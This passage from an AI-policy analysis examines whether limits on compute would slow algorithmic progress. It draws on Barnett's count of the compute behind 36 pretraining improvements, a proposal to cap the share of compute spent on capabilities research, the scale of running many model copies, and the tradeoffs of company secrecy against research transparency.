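The efficiency gains might slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper lists 36 pretraining improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments from the paper that introduced it and estimated the speed of the hardware.

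About half of the 36 improvements would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. Nine used almost no compute, often because they do the same calculation more efficiently and so need no training run to confirm the result. Some of these nine still need many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many processors, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

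Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. But the compute needed to develop an algorithmic improvement is rising. Among improvements that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and, if it needs a significant number of operations, 10^24 of them. Training a frontier model in 2025 took 10 to 100 times as many operations.

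The largest gap in this evidence is failed experiments, because published papers describe the idea that worked and companies may have tried many others first. The count also leaves out most later tests at full scale, everything that closed companies kept to themselves, and all improvements made after pretraining. Barnett also notes a bias in the other direction, since researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully.

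Counting improvements also gives minor and major ones equal weight. Josephson attributed nearly all past gains to advances that work best at large scale, mostly the transformer. But Barnett's data don't support the conclusion that a small cluster could never have found the important ideas. The transformer's original experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine, and one H100 could repeat them in little more than a day, although the transformer's full value appeared only in large runs.

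If algorithms improve only as fast as spending on compute grows, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, limits on chips would slow the leaders much more than Barnett expects. Either way, the need for experiments does little to stop copying, because a follower can use the successful methods without repeating the failures. The need for experiments does support the aim of slowing progress at the frontier, where developers have to find new methods themselves.

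*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. Independent auditors would check the share, and there would be no limit on the size of a single run. More efficient training doesn't get around such a limit, because research takes up a large part of a company's chips however small the final run becomes. In one of the paper's examples, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

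A cap on the share of compute used for research still lets research compute grow with the company's total. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the research compute, but if the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, research compute is back to its old level after about 19 months. Larsen and Dean don't expect the year to be enough by itself and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting.

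### Running a model on a large scale

Training a capable model takes far fewer chips than using it to do the work of millions of people. OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, by the estimate given earlier. If it uses 1 million to 2 million H100-equivalents to generate its tokens, a group with 1,000 H100-equivalents could run 10,000 to 20,000 AI researchers.

Ten thousand expert-level AI workers are too few to compete with a leading company or transform a country's economy. Controls on chips therefore keep much of their value for the balance of power between states, even when many groups can train similar models. But 10,000 would be more than enough for a serious cyberattack, and one copy might be enough to help a terrorist, so limiting the number of copies offers little protection against these harms.

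### Secret methods

A more efficient algorithm lets other developers use fewer chips only if they learn about it, and AI companies try to keep them from learning. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing even rough figures for training compute was a competitive disadvantage.

The four-month gap between closed and downloadable models suggests that secrecy protects a lead only temporarily. To make rivals catch up more slowly, a company would have to restrict access to its strongest models as well as its methods, and give up much of the revenue that pays for its chips.

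Secrecy also makes thresholds harder to set. Inspectors who don't know the most efficient training methods can't tell how small a cluster they need to worry about. A regulator relying on outsiders' estimates of Claude's training compute would have set the threshold too high.

Plan A deliberately gives up secrecy. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs, would be visible to everyone. Governments could then notice a dangerous line of research and agree to ban it. The drawback is that a hidden project gets each published method immediately, without having to rediscover or steal it.

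The plan is meant to reduce this drawback by getting most progress from larger training runs, since a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data center. It also favors algorithmic improvements that are hard to transfer, such as those that work only at large scale or on particular hardware. Monitored companies would therefore deliberately use more chips than the most efficient path requires, which makes the supply of new chips more important to the agreement.
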